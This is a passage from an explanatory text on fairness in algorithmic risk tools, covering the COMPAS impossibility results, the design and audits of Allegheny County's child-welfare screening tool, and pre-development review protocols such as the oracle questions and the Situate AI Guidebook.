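The group with more real cases gets more correct flags, and at a fixed PPV it must also get more false ones. Fewer members of that group lack the outcome, so a larger share of those who lack it are wrongly flagged. The model does not use group membership in this example, and the difference can arise without anyone intending it.

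The agency could lower the first group's false-flag rate to 13% and keep the PPV at 70%, but only by catching 150 of the 500 real cases instead of 350, which would raise the missed rate from 30% to 70%. Chouldechova calculates that matching the false-flag rates in the Broward data while keeping the PPV equal would also mean missing around 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests it may be better to let the PPV differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

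*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves. It considered three requirements, which were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with the outcome, and the same for people without it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those conditions is nearly met. The result also applies to human judgement.

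Better prediction reduces the total unfairness on these three measures. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome, this total depends on how unevenly the outcome falls across the groups, multiplied by the model's mean squared error (the average squared gap between score and outcome). Halving the error therefore halves the total. COMPAS had a lot of room to improve, since in ProPublica's analysis it ranked a random pair of defendants correctly only about 64% of the time.

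### Whose complaint counts

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, an agency that chooses a fairness measure is choosing whose complaint to act on. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the PPV reflects the share of people in jail who are innocent, while the false-flag rate reflects the share of innocent people who are in jail. A judge deciding how far to trust a flag cares about the PPV, a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the false-flag rate, and a future victim cares about the missed rate.

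The choice can affect how long people are imprisoned. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences are 12 months and zero, then with the Broward error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of 5.4 months, compared with 2.8 months for White defendants. Among those who would reoffend, the averages are 8.6 and 6.3 months. These gaps arise even though a flag indicates about the same likelihood of reoffending for both races.

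An agency still has to choose which complaint to put first, even if it tests more measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. The agency should therefore state its choice, explain it, and ask the people affected whether they agree.

### The case for one cut-off

Some researchers think the false-flag rate is the wrong thing to equalise. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, including among people far from the cut-off. Two groups can therefore have different error rates even when the agency treats people with the same risk alike. A single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, and the cut-off rule also recommends it if the costs of error are the same for everyone.

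*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) supports this with an example from diabetes screening, which assumes that screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. With that cut-off, the rate of missed cases is below 0.1% for Asian patients and higher for White patients. A clinic could make both rates 0.7% by screening White patients whose risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5%. But some White patients would then have a test they don't need, and some Asian patients at real risk would go without one.

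This is convincing for diabetes, where either error harms the patient and a blood test can confirm the diagnosis. It is weaker for detention, where a false flag harms the defendant but a missed case mostly harms the public, so "the same standard" means a standard that one side set for the other. US law may still require that standard. Green (2021) notes in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that anti-discrimination law would generally bar attempts to replace equal predictive value with another measure.

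### Changing the target, the behaviour or the action

All the COMPAS figures count re-arrests, which are a poor record of reoffending. Chouldechova acknowledges that this could make her own comparisons misleading. In 2015, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than White ones, more of the White defendants who seemed to be wrongly flagged did in fact reoffend, and the equal PPV that Northpointe relied on would disappear.

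*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses this point to dispute the common claim that fairer models endanger the public. Researchers usually measure that danger as a loss of accuracy in predicting re-arrest. If re-arrest is a biased outcome, a model that predicts it less well may predict crime just as well or better. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the danger is unproven. As the paper acknowledges, reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, so nobody can check whether the fairer model predicts crime better.

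They also see no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Green partly disagrees and attributes the gap in reoffending to both racial inequality and faulty measurement. If the gap exists only in the records, an agency could remove the conflict between the measures by collecting better data. If the gap is real, the conflict will remain until the conditions that cause the gap change.

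*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* gives a practical reason for testing validity before comparing error rates. A team that finds unequal error rates often retrains the model with a penalty for the inequality, without changing what the model predicts. If the model fails a validity test, the team has to reconsider whether it chose the right target and whether to use prediction at all. But a model with a valid target can still have unequal error rates.

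Another reply is that base rates may not be fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal PPV can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. By Chouldechova's identity, if some flags are wrong, both can hold only if the rule makes the groups' base rates equal. That might happen with tax rules that people know and plan around. It seems unlikely with COMPAS, because few defendants know how it calculates a score.

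Green proposes changing what happens to people with high scores. If a flag led to support instead of jail, a false flag would do much less damage. He cites places that stopped seeking pretrial detention for minor and non-violent charges and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites support programmes that reduced reoffending. He wants governments to reduce the underlying differences in risk too, through education, welfare and housing.

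In the cut-off rule, replacing jail with support makes *c*<sub>F</sub> smaller, so the cut-off falls and the parties have less to disagree about. But the identity still holds, and a different group may now have reason to complain. COMPAS missed 48% of White reoffenders and 28% of Black reoffenders. If a flag brought drug treatment or help with housing, White reoffenders would be more likely than Black reoffenders to go without it. If the support programs had enough places, the agency could lower the cut-off until it missed few people in either group. Doing the same with jail would mean detaining many more people who would never have reoffended.

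## Choices of inputs, scores and cut-offs in the Allegheny child-welfare tool

Once an agency has chosen a target, its developers still have to choose which records the model uses, whether a score describes one child or a whole household, and what staff see on the screen. These choices help determine which families an investigator visits. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. The tool is a good case for studying these choices because the county has published much of its design and given data to outside researchers, including critics.

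### What the call screener decides

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has about 1.2 million residents. The county must investigate reports that allege child abuse, but it has discretion over other child-welfare reports, which mostly allege neglect. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017 were discretionary. For these, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The tool informs only this decision, and the investigators who visit families never see the score.

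Screeners could already use a county database to look up everyone named in a report. The database links records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental health care. But screeners had little guidance on how to use what they found, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped build the tool.) When researchers scored old reports with the first model, they found that screeners had sent investigators to 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those investigations led to a child's removal within two years. Screeners had also closed one in four of the highest-risk cases without an investigation.

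The model gives every child in the household a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the records the developers used to set the scale, so a child with a 20 is in the top 5% for predicted risk. In the test data for version 2, only about 55% of reports in which a child scored 20 led to a removal within two years (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*).

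The screener sees only the highest score among the children, or a label instead of a number. The labels follow rules that the county calls "protocols" and has changed over time.

| Label | Rule in 2019 | Rule in 2024 | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | A score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | A score above 17 and a child under 16 | Investigate |
| Low risk | No score above 10 and every child at least 12 | No score above 12 and every child at least 7 | Do not investigate |
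| None | All other reports | All other reports | None; the screener sees the score |

Supervisors can override either default. In the version 2 test data, 24% of reports met the high-risk rule, and 48% of those led to a removal. The rule identified 54% of all reports that led to a removal. The county had set the original threshold to include as many children at risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries as possible. That is a good reason for a low cut-off, but it doesn't establish how many needless investigations would be too many.

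### Removal from home as the target

The first version predicted whether a court would remove a child from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores. In November 2018 the county introduced Version 2, which predicts only removal. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that high scores for repeat reports could reflect custody disputes, and that racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage. The repeat-report scores also added nothing to the removal scores when the developers compared both with hospital records.

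One objection to the remaining target is that it measures what the county does, which may differ from what happens to the child. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* answers that the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides on removals after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. This is partly right, since a judge can refuse, but judges see only the families that the county has investigated and brought to court. If investigators are quicker to suspect poor parents, more poor parents will appear before a judge. The developers call concerns of this kind valid.

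The training data also limit what the score can mean. An agency sees removals only among the families it investigates, so version 2 could be trained only on the 45,801 investigated records out of 82,211. Its score estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates, not the danger to the child if it doesn't.

To show that the scores track real harm, the developers linked them to records from the children's hospital that most families in the county use. They compared the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report with the odds after other reports. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

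| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

This supports the choice of target, because the county doesn't decide which children get hurt. The true link may be stronger, since an investigation or a removal could have protected some of the high-risk children. But the developers noted that the link is weaker for Black children in every row, so a high-risk label is weaker evidence of danger for a Black child than for another child.

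The cancer row serves as a check because neglect does not cause childhood cancer, so a score that picks out maltreatment should not predict it. The developers saw no strong correlation and concluded that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". The cancer ratio for all children is consistent with that conclusion, since it could be due to chance. Among children who are not Black, however, the ratio for cancer is higher than the ratio for abuse, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 2.43. Cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but part of the link between scores and hospital visits may come from something other than maltreatment, such as how often a family uses that hospital.

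The county's description of the score no longer matches the model's target. As of October 2026, the county's page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as in use, and says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A screener or parent who relied on this description would not know that the developers trained the model on removals.

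### One score for the whole household

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool's design. The auditors worked mainly with the model the county was using in July 2021, which they call version 2.1. They applied it to referrals from 2010 to 2014, nearly the same records the developers had used to build version 2, and also had three months of live data from early 2021. They lacked the training data for the first version and for version 3, which was in use when they published, but they believed that several of the same design choices persisted. They twice asked the county for comment and received none. Rittenhouse and colleagues number the versions differently, dating version 3 to July 2019.

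The auditors first examined the decision to give each household one score. In their example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the report is about the five-year-old. The whole family gets the high-risk label because one child scored 18 and at least one child is under 16. The screener isn't shown the five-year-old's low score or which child's score led to the label.

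Taking the highest score also makes high scores more common among families. By design, about 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one child scoring that high (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share much of their family history, so the real effect is smaller, but larger families still have more chances to reach the threshold.

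In the audited data, 33% of Black households would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. The auditors counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone on the report as Black. The scores of individual children were similar in the two groups except at 1 and 20. Family size does not explain the difference between households, because Black households had higher scores on average than other households with the same number of children.

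The county has a reasonable argument for looking at everyone. An investigator visits a home, and one child in danger is reason enough to go, even if the other two are safe. Even before the tool existed, the county required screeners to assess every child on a report. But that policy doesn't require hiding the individual scores. A screener who could see all three might ask about the fifteen-year-old before deciding.

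Household scoring also affects test results. The developers mostly reported how well the model ranked individual children, but screeners use it to rank households. The auditors compared six ways of combining scores and outcomes, and the tool often did best under the developers' method. Under methods closer to how screeners use it, the tool sometimes had a lower AUC, more false flags and wider racial gaps. For the first version, the developers reported an AUC of about 0.77, then found that some children in the test data had siblings in the training data, which made prediction look easier than it was. The county later reported an AUC of 0.70.

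### Probation, behavioural health and "ever-in" records

Race is not an input to the model, but several inputs record things that are much more common among Black families. The auditors looked closely at inputs they call "ever-in" records, which show whether anyone on the report has ever had contact with a public system.

| Someone on the report has ever | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
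| Been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The tool's first version used benefit records, but version 2 dropped them because the data had changed. The jail input counts any stay, regardless of the charge or whether a conviction followed. A mother who spent a night in jail at 19 and was never convicted still has that record when someone reports her child ten years later, and she cannot remove it.

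The auditors retrained the model without such inputs to test how much they improve the predictions. Removing the juvenile-probation data lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. It also reduced by more than 10% the share of families with a probation record who would be labelled high-risk. Removing the "ever-in" records also lowered the AUC to 0.737. Even removing these records together with the probation and behavioural-health data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

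Version 2.1 had three behavioural-health inputs: whether the child named as the victim had a record of using such services, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how long ago a parent had last used them. The records come from public agencies, so they usually omit a parent who sees a private therapist but include one who gets the same treatment through a public programme. The auditors found pairs of children in the county's data who were identical on every input except the alleged perpetrator's record. The child whose alleged perpetrator had a record scored up to three points higher. Three points would raise a 15 to an 18, enough to trigger the high-risk label in a household with a young child.

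This could discourage parents from seeking help, though the auditors did not measure whether it does. The county generally defends its inputs by saying that each has significant predictive power. It also points out that in the tool's first version, public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, so contact with a public service doesn't always count against a family.

Removing the "ever-in" records would narrow the overall racial gap only slightly. Among reports with at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without those records, the gap was still 15.6 points. The stronger objection is that these inputs raise an individual family's score for something it cannot change, while adding little to the model's predictions.

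### Choosing among equally accurate models

A model can lose whole categories of data and predict almost as well because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. A family with a probation record often also has earlier child-welfare reports, and a model retrained without probation data gives more weight to those reports. The predictions change for particular families, but overall accuracy hardly changes. Researchers use the term model multiplicity when several models do a task about equally well but differ in their inputs or structure, and often in whom they flag.

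The AUC can't be used to distinguish such models, because it depends only on how many pairs of cases a model ranks correctly. Suppose neither the Smiths nor the Joneses would ever lose a child to foster care. One model ranks the Joneses correctly but wrongly ranks the Smiths as higher risk than ten families that would, because Mr Smith was once in jail. Another model ranks the Smiths correctly but wrongly ranks the Joneses above the same ten families, because the Joneses have moved house often. The two models have the same AUC but lead an investigator to visit different families.

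The developers' tests for version 2 show the same thing on a larger scale. The developers compared the model they chose, which is based on a weighted sum of inputs (LASSO), with two models that combine many decision trees.

| | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Reports with the high-risk label | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Labelled reports that led to removal | 47.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
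| Removals that the label caught | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |

Vaithianathan and colleagues note that the models identify different families as high-risk. They chose LASSO partly because its accuracy was similar across races and partly because a simple list of weights is easier to install and check. This was a sensible choice, though LASSO's AUC was about 0.004 lower than the random forest's. Dropping the juvenile-probation inputs would have lowered the AUC by about 0.002. Since the county accepted the larger loss for easier maintenance, it could have accepted the smaller one to avoid counting a teenager's probation against the whole family.

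Whether to include an input such as probation history is a policy choice that accuracy can't settle. Some residents may think that a history of probation is relevant to a child's safety and should count even if it adds little accuracy, while others may think that a family should not be penalized for it twice. Statisticians have no special authority to decide. For the first version, the developers described one threshold for selecting inputs as "rather arbitrary", and the auditors argue that families were subject to a policy that nobody had debated.

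Dropping an input can barely change the AUC and still make the model worse at identifying children in serious danger. The county cares most about these children, but they are few, and the AUC averages over all pairs of cases. Before dropping an input, the county should check how many more home removals and serious injuries the model would miss at the high-risk threshold without it. If there are almost none, the county has little reason to keep an input that many families consider unfair.

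### What the ethical review asked

Before the launch, the county commissioned a review from the academics Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. The county published the review with its response in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

Dare and Gambrill mainly compared the tool with existing practice. Screeners already made mistakes and had biases, so the reviewers asked whether the tool would make fewer mistakes and make bias easier to see. They thought it would, and found the tool ethically appropriate subject to their recommendations, which included staff training, limits on who sees the score, continued monitoring and enough money for services. They even said they could hardly imagine an ethical argument against using "the most accurate predictive instrument".

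The ethical analysis of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) treated racial disparities in the data as less of a concern than in policing. A biased policing model sends officers to search more young Black men, which produces more arrests and more biased data. A high AFST score leads to a visit in which a professional can find out whether the child is at risk and offer help. The county agreed that its interventions are meant to protect. The distinction is fair if the visit helps. But an investigation can also end with a child in foster care, and that outcome becomes training data for the next version.

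The county accepted most of the recommendations. It gave staff three hours of training, commissioned two outside evaluations and restricted access to the score. But it did not fully address two of the reviewers' concerns. The reviewers wanted rules for using information about relatives who were not the main concern of a call. The county replied that consent and privacy were not relevant concerns, because screeners could already see the data. This addressed whether staff may read an uncle's jail record, but not whether the record should raise a child's score. The reviewers also questioned the value of better prediction if the services that follow don't work. The county shared this concern but replied that its immediate aim was to choose the right children to investigate.

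Neither document discusses whether removal is a good proxy for harm, or whether jail and probation records belong among the inputs. The review mentions that a household is assigned the highest score of any child in it, but doesn't discuss the alternatives. It also assumes that one instrument is the most accurate. If several models are equally accurate, the principle of using the most accurate one doesn't determine which the county should choose.

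The design also changed after the review. In 2017 the county promised that the score would never override a worker's clinical judgement. By 2019 supervisors had to justify in writing any decision not to investigate a high-risk family, and the county was considering "a stronger approach" to make staff agree more often with very high and very low scores. It was also exploring whether to show scores to investigators' supervisors, but by 2024 it had not given them to anyone who investigates families. Changes like these warrant a new review because Dare and Gambrill's argument relied on professionals being free to disagree.

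### How screeners use the score

Staff have often made decisions that didn't match the score. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they investigated 61% of reports with scores that were supposed to make an investigation mandatory, and 31% of reports with low scores. The county's explanation is that many of the high-scoring children are teenagers whose reports don't sound like abuse or neglect. The model scores them highly because of their long histories with county services, and the hospital data suggest that they do face a higher risk of injury, including self-harm. The county wondered whether to offer them other support. A screener may therefore accept that a teenager is at high risk, as the score indicates, but decide that a child-welfare investigation is the wrong response to self-harm.

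During the tool's first year, a technical fault showed screeners some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared screeners' decisions with the wrong and correct scores and found that the decisions matched the correct scores better. Screeners had other information about the families and seem to have noticed when a score didn't fit. The county uses this result in its defence of the tool, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The result is good evidence that screeners don't follow the score blindly, although it comes from the tool's early days, when staff still remembered working without it.

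The same county paper summarises less favourable findings from interviews that Anna Kawakami and co-authors held with screeners. The screeners did not know which facts the model used or how it weighed them. Some felt pressure to follow the score and thought that managers ignored their feedback. Screeners reran the tool with slightly different data to find out how it worked. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as a collaborative "game" and adds that screeners considered the tool unreliable. In an earlier survey for the county, 94% of screeners said they understood what the score predicts. But staff can know that a score predicts removal without knowing why a particular family has a 17, and they need to know why to decide when to overrule it.

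The county's paper attributes much of the distrust to misunderstanding and proposes better training. Training would reduce some of the distrust, but a screener who suspects that a score is high mainly because a family is poor has identified a real feature of the data, which training will not remove. The paper does not cite the 2023 audit, which deals with that kind of complaint.

More recent research suggests that such scores may change fewer decisions than either side expects. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of child-welfare caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision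 to match it. They did not object to algorithmic tools on principle. If Allegheny's screeners behave similarly, the labels at the two ends of the scale matter much more than the difference between a 9 and a 13.

### Effects on racial gaps

Critics and defenders of the tool both cite seemingly contradictory studies of racial disparities. One group of researchers found that screeners reduce the tool's disparities, while another found that the tool reduces disparities in the screeners' decisions.

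Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and co-authors published the first finding in 2022. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows the share of children in discretionary reports whom the county investigated, and the share it would have investigated if it had followed the scores automatically.

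| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The tool alone would have produced a far wider gap between Black and White children than screeners did. Part of the reason may be that the overall investigation rate is higher in the simulation, at about 59% of Black and White children together, compared with 47% when screeners decided. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the "mandatory" scores alone covered only 26% of children and the gap was still 11.7 points (32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children).

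Stapleton and colleagues also withdrew the claim that the tool alone was more accurate than screeners. It had seemed 4.5 points more accurate with the old data, but was 2 points less accurate with the new data. They concluded that nobody can tell from these data which is better, and they doubt that the comparison is fair to screeners, who are not trying to predict removals.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the simulation is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compared Black and White families before and after the county introduced the tool, using almost 80,000 discretionary reports from 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the county was about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk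 reports. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

Both findings can be true, because the first compares screeners using the tool with the tool alone, and the second compares them with screeners working without it. Screeners using the tool may make less unequal decisions than either would alone. The county has good reason to prefer the second comparison, since it shows what changed when the county introduced the tool. The first becomes more relevant if the county makes the defaults harder to override, because decisions would then move closer to the tool's own.

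The size of the improvement is uncertain. Stapleton and colleagues' raw figures show almost no change after the county introduced the tool, though the figures cover a shorter period and count children instead of reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues have to assume that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. They support this assumption with earlier trends and, for removals, with a comparison group of abuse reports, which the county always investigates. Their study is careful, but two of its three authors have an interest in the result.

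They also report that errors fell for both Black and White children. They define errors using later removals, so a family counts as wrongly investigated if no removal follows. Investigators didn't see the scores, so the scores couldn't have directly influenced their decisions. But the test still relies on removal, the same outcome the model predicts. If the county removes some children who would have been safe at home, those cases count as successes.

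Stanford University's evaluations for the county are more mixed than its summaries suggest. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, found that under the first version a larger share of investigated children needed services or were soon reported again, which suggests that screeners were choosing better. Part of this effect faded, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). The 2019 evaluation found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, which was one of the county's original aims.

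The second evaluation compared 2015–16 with October 2019 to March 2021. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared. Neither change was statistically significant, which the county's 2024 paper omits when it repeats the figures. The gap in opening cases for services shrank by 92%, a statistically significant change. Most of the later period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when much else changed.

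### Effects on children's safety

A narrower racial gap doesn't show that children are safer. The best evidence on safety comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. Access to the score reduced children's hospital visits for injuries, an outcome that doesn't depend on the agency's own decisions and so avoids the circularity in the Allegheny studies. The tool also appeared to reduce racial gaps in investigations among low-risk children, but the estimates are imprecise because only about 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black.

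The Colorado workers seem to have used the score to free their attention for other details of a report. They saw it as information, without a default decision attached, whereas Allegheny's high-risk label replaces the number with a recommendation to investigate. The Colorado result therefore supports giving screeners a score more than it supports Allegheny's protocols. Allegheny decided against a randomised trial of its own, mainly for practical reasons.

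## Written questions to answer before a model is built

Allegheny County's ethical reviewers could have asked, without seeing any data, whether removal from home was a good proxy for harm. Researchers have since drawn up questions for agencies to answer in writing at the start, when the idea is still easy to drop.

### What to ask an oracle

Coston and colleagues sketch a protocol in five parts. The agency first describes the decision it wants to support, including its goals, the criteria staff apply, and the decisions that come before and after. It then answers three sets of questions: whether the model's target measures what the agency wants to know, whether the agency has good reasons for the inputs it chose, and whether the people and years in the training data resemble those the model will be used for. Finally, it states what it hopes to gain from a model and weighs that against the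 problems it has found.

In the main exercise, which concerns the model's target, the agency imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future and writes down what it would ask. For a child-welfare hotline, the sample question is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then lists the outcomes in its data and explains how each differs from the oracle's answer, when staff record it, and for which people the two are most likely to differ.

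Rent office officials might ask the oracle whether an applicant is deliberately hiding income. Suppose their records contain four outcomes a model could predict instead.

| Outcome in the records | Who has it without hiding income | Who hides income without having it |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment within a year | Shift workers who reported a change late, and victims of clerks' mistakes | People with cash wages that nobody noticed |
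| Payment refused after a check | People who could not find a document in time | People with convincing false papers |
| Referral to the fraud team | People whom an investigator distrusted without good reason | People whom no investigator looked at |
| Conviction for fraud | Very few people | Almost everyone, because the office rarely prosecutes |

Asking for whom the outcomes diverge is especially useful. Of the 300 overpayments that the office's model flagged, 60 involved hidden income. Suppose 200 of the 300 went to shift workers, 20 of whom were hiding income, and 100 went to salaried applicants, 40 of whom were hiding income. Then 10% of the flagged overpayments to shift workers involved hidden income, compared with 40% of those to salaried applicants. A model that predicts overpayments does not account for this difference, so it makes shift workers look more dishonest than they are.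 The office would not know these figures before reviewing files, but a clerk who handles late reports could have guessed that the rate would be lower for shift workers.

Coston and colleagues also want the agency to list any of its goals that no available outcome addresses. For example, a tenants' union might ask the oracle which families are claiming less than they are owed, but nothing in the table would provide even an approximate answer.

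The sample answer to the oracle question for the hotline leaves out what the agency will do during the year, so the oracle would not warn of harm that an investigation was going to prevent. The agency should instead ask what will happen if it does nothing. Coston and colleagues address this in follow-up questions about whether the decision affects the outcome and whether staff can observe the outcome after every decision, but a busy official might stop after the first answer.

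Staff also describe the training data and list what has changed since it was collected, to check whether the model will suit the place where the agency uses it. In the hotline example, the state began in 2019 to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so later calls include some that nobody would have made before. The agency also has to justify the model by naming a specific benefit, such as summarising records that call screeners have no time to read. The rent office might find that a text message reminding people to report changes would prevent more overpayments than a model would.

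Coston and colleagues want developers, managers, frontline staff and community members to answer the questions together. They suggest that agencies publish the answers, and that an independent board might review them, much as ethics boards review research on people. They describe the protocol as a skeleton, with the detailed questions still to be written.

### Reading Rotterdam's list of inputs

The protocol also requires evidence that the agency's inputs could plausibly raise or lower the risk it cares about. The Dutch city of Rotterdam would have struggled to provide this evidence. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model first developed by the consulting firm Accenture to score about 30,000 welfare recipients on their risk of fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023 as *Inside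 the Suspicion Machine*.

The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, ability in Dutch, the length of a person's last relationship, whether the person played sports, and how often they had emailed the city. Others recorded caseworkers' impressions, such as how well someone could persuade other people. The journalists found that the model discriminated by ethnicity, gender, age and parenthood, and picked out cases little better than random selection would.

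How much of this could someone have seen by reading the list?

| Input | What a reader could notice | What a reader could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in Dutch | It separates many migrants from people who grew up in the country | How much it changes the score |
| Gender and age | The city is treating people differently for things they cannot change | Which gender or age group would score higher |
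| Children and relationships | Family life affects who comes under suspicion | Whether parents would score higher or lower |
| Caseworkers' impressions | Two caseworkers might describe the same person differently | Whether the impressions have any connection with fraud |

The ethnic disadvantage was the easiest to foresee, because fluency in a country's language is closely tied to where people grew up. The disadvantage to women was harder to foresee. A reader of the list could object on principle to the use of gender, but could not tell whether the model would count it against women or men without running the model.

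Asking whether each input was plausibly related to fraud would have caught some of the others, such as whether someone plays sports. An official could defend using the length of a relationship, though it sounds just as irrelevant, because Dutch welfare payments depend on whether someone lives with a partner. The city would still have had to decide whether a possible link to fraud justified the intrusion.

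An outside review had warned by 2021, two years before the journalists published their measurements, that some of the data could produce biased results. This supports the claim that the problem was visible without a full test of the model. It is weaker evidence that officials would have seen the problem in 2017, when nobody had made them look, because the review came after the city had used the model for years. As with the hospital model, a list without suspicious inputs would not have shown that the model was fair.

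### The Situate AI Guidebook

A list of inputs is useful only if someone who understands them reads it in time. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) presents a process for bringing such people together. The researchers developed it with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Some of the frontline participants were social-work students with field experience, because the agencies could supply only a few workers.

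Over eight months, each participant listed questions they thought an agency should discuss before going ahead with a model. They then saw what earlier participants had written and could add to it or object. The result was 132 questions on four topics.

| Topic | Questions | Suggested participants, at a minimum | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | Leaders, developers, frontline workers, community members | If the tool worked perfectly, what problems might it create elsewhere? |
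| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Developers, frontline workers, community members, legal experts | Can the people affected take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Developers | Have the definitions in the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Leaders, developers, frontline workers | How far does the team that will monitor the tool fall short of an ideal one? |

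The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses the topics and invites the participants. Participants don't have to discuss all 132 questions. For example, the guidebook recommends 19 of the 52 questions about goals, and participants can swap in others. After the workshop, the facilitator writes a short report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any unfinished tasks, and the main arguments against it with the agency's replies. The group meets again as it completes the tasks. The agency then publishes the report, invites comments and explains how it will respond.

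Kawakami and colleagues originally wanted everyone at the workshop to agree on the recommendation. Participants considered this impractical because people in an agency have different values, so the final version records disagreements instead. Recording them is more honest, but it also means leaders can go ahead over everyone else's objections. Some frontline workers were worried about speaking up, and one suggested that frontline workers meet separately first and bring their concerns to the main workshop in writing.

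Community members have an uncertain place in the process. Advocates helped to write the questions, and the guidebook recommends including community members in discussions of goals and ethics. But Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that this version is for conversations among agency staff and lacks the guidance needed to bring in outsiders. (Consulting affected people takes more than an invitation to a staff workshop.)

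The division of topics also has a weakness, because the question of who should decide which inputs to include falls under data and modelling, where developers are the only suggested participants. In Rotterdam, such a meeting might have included no caseworker to explain how colleagues recorded their impressions, and nobody who had learned Dutch as an adult. Facilitators can invite more people, and they should do so for this topic.

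### Needed and achievable performance

Even a team that agrees on its goals may be planning a model that cannot work well enough. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, before development starts, teams compare the performance a model would need to be useful and avoid harm with the performance it is likely to reach, given the data and the difficulty of the task.

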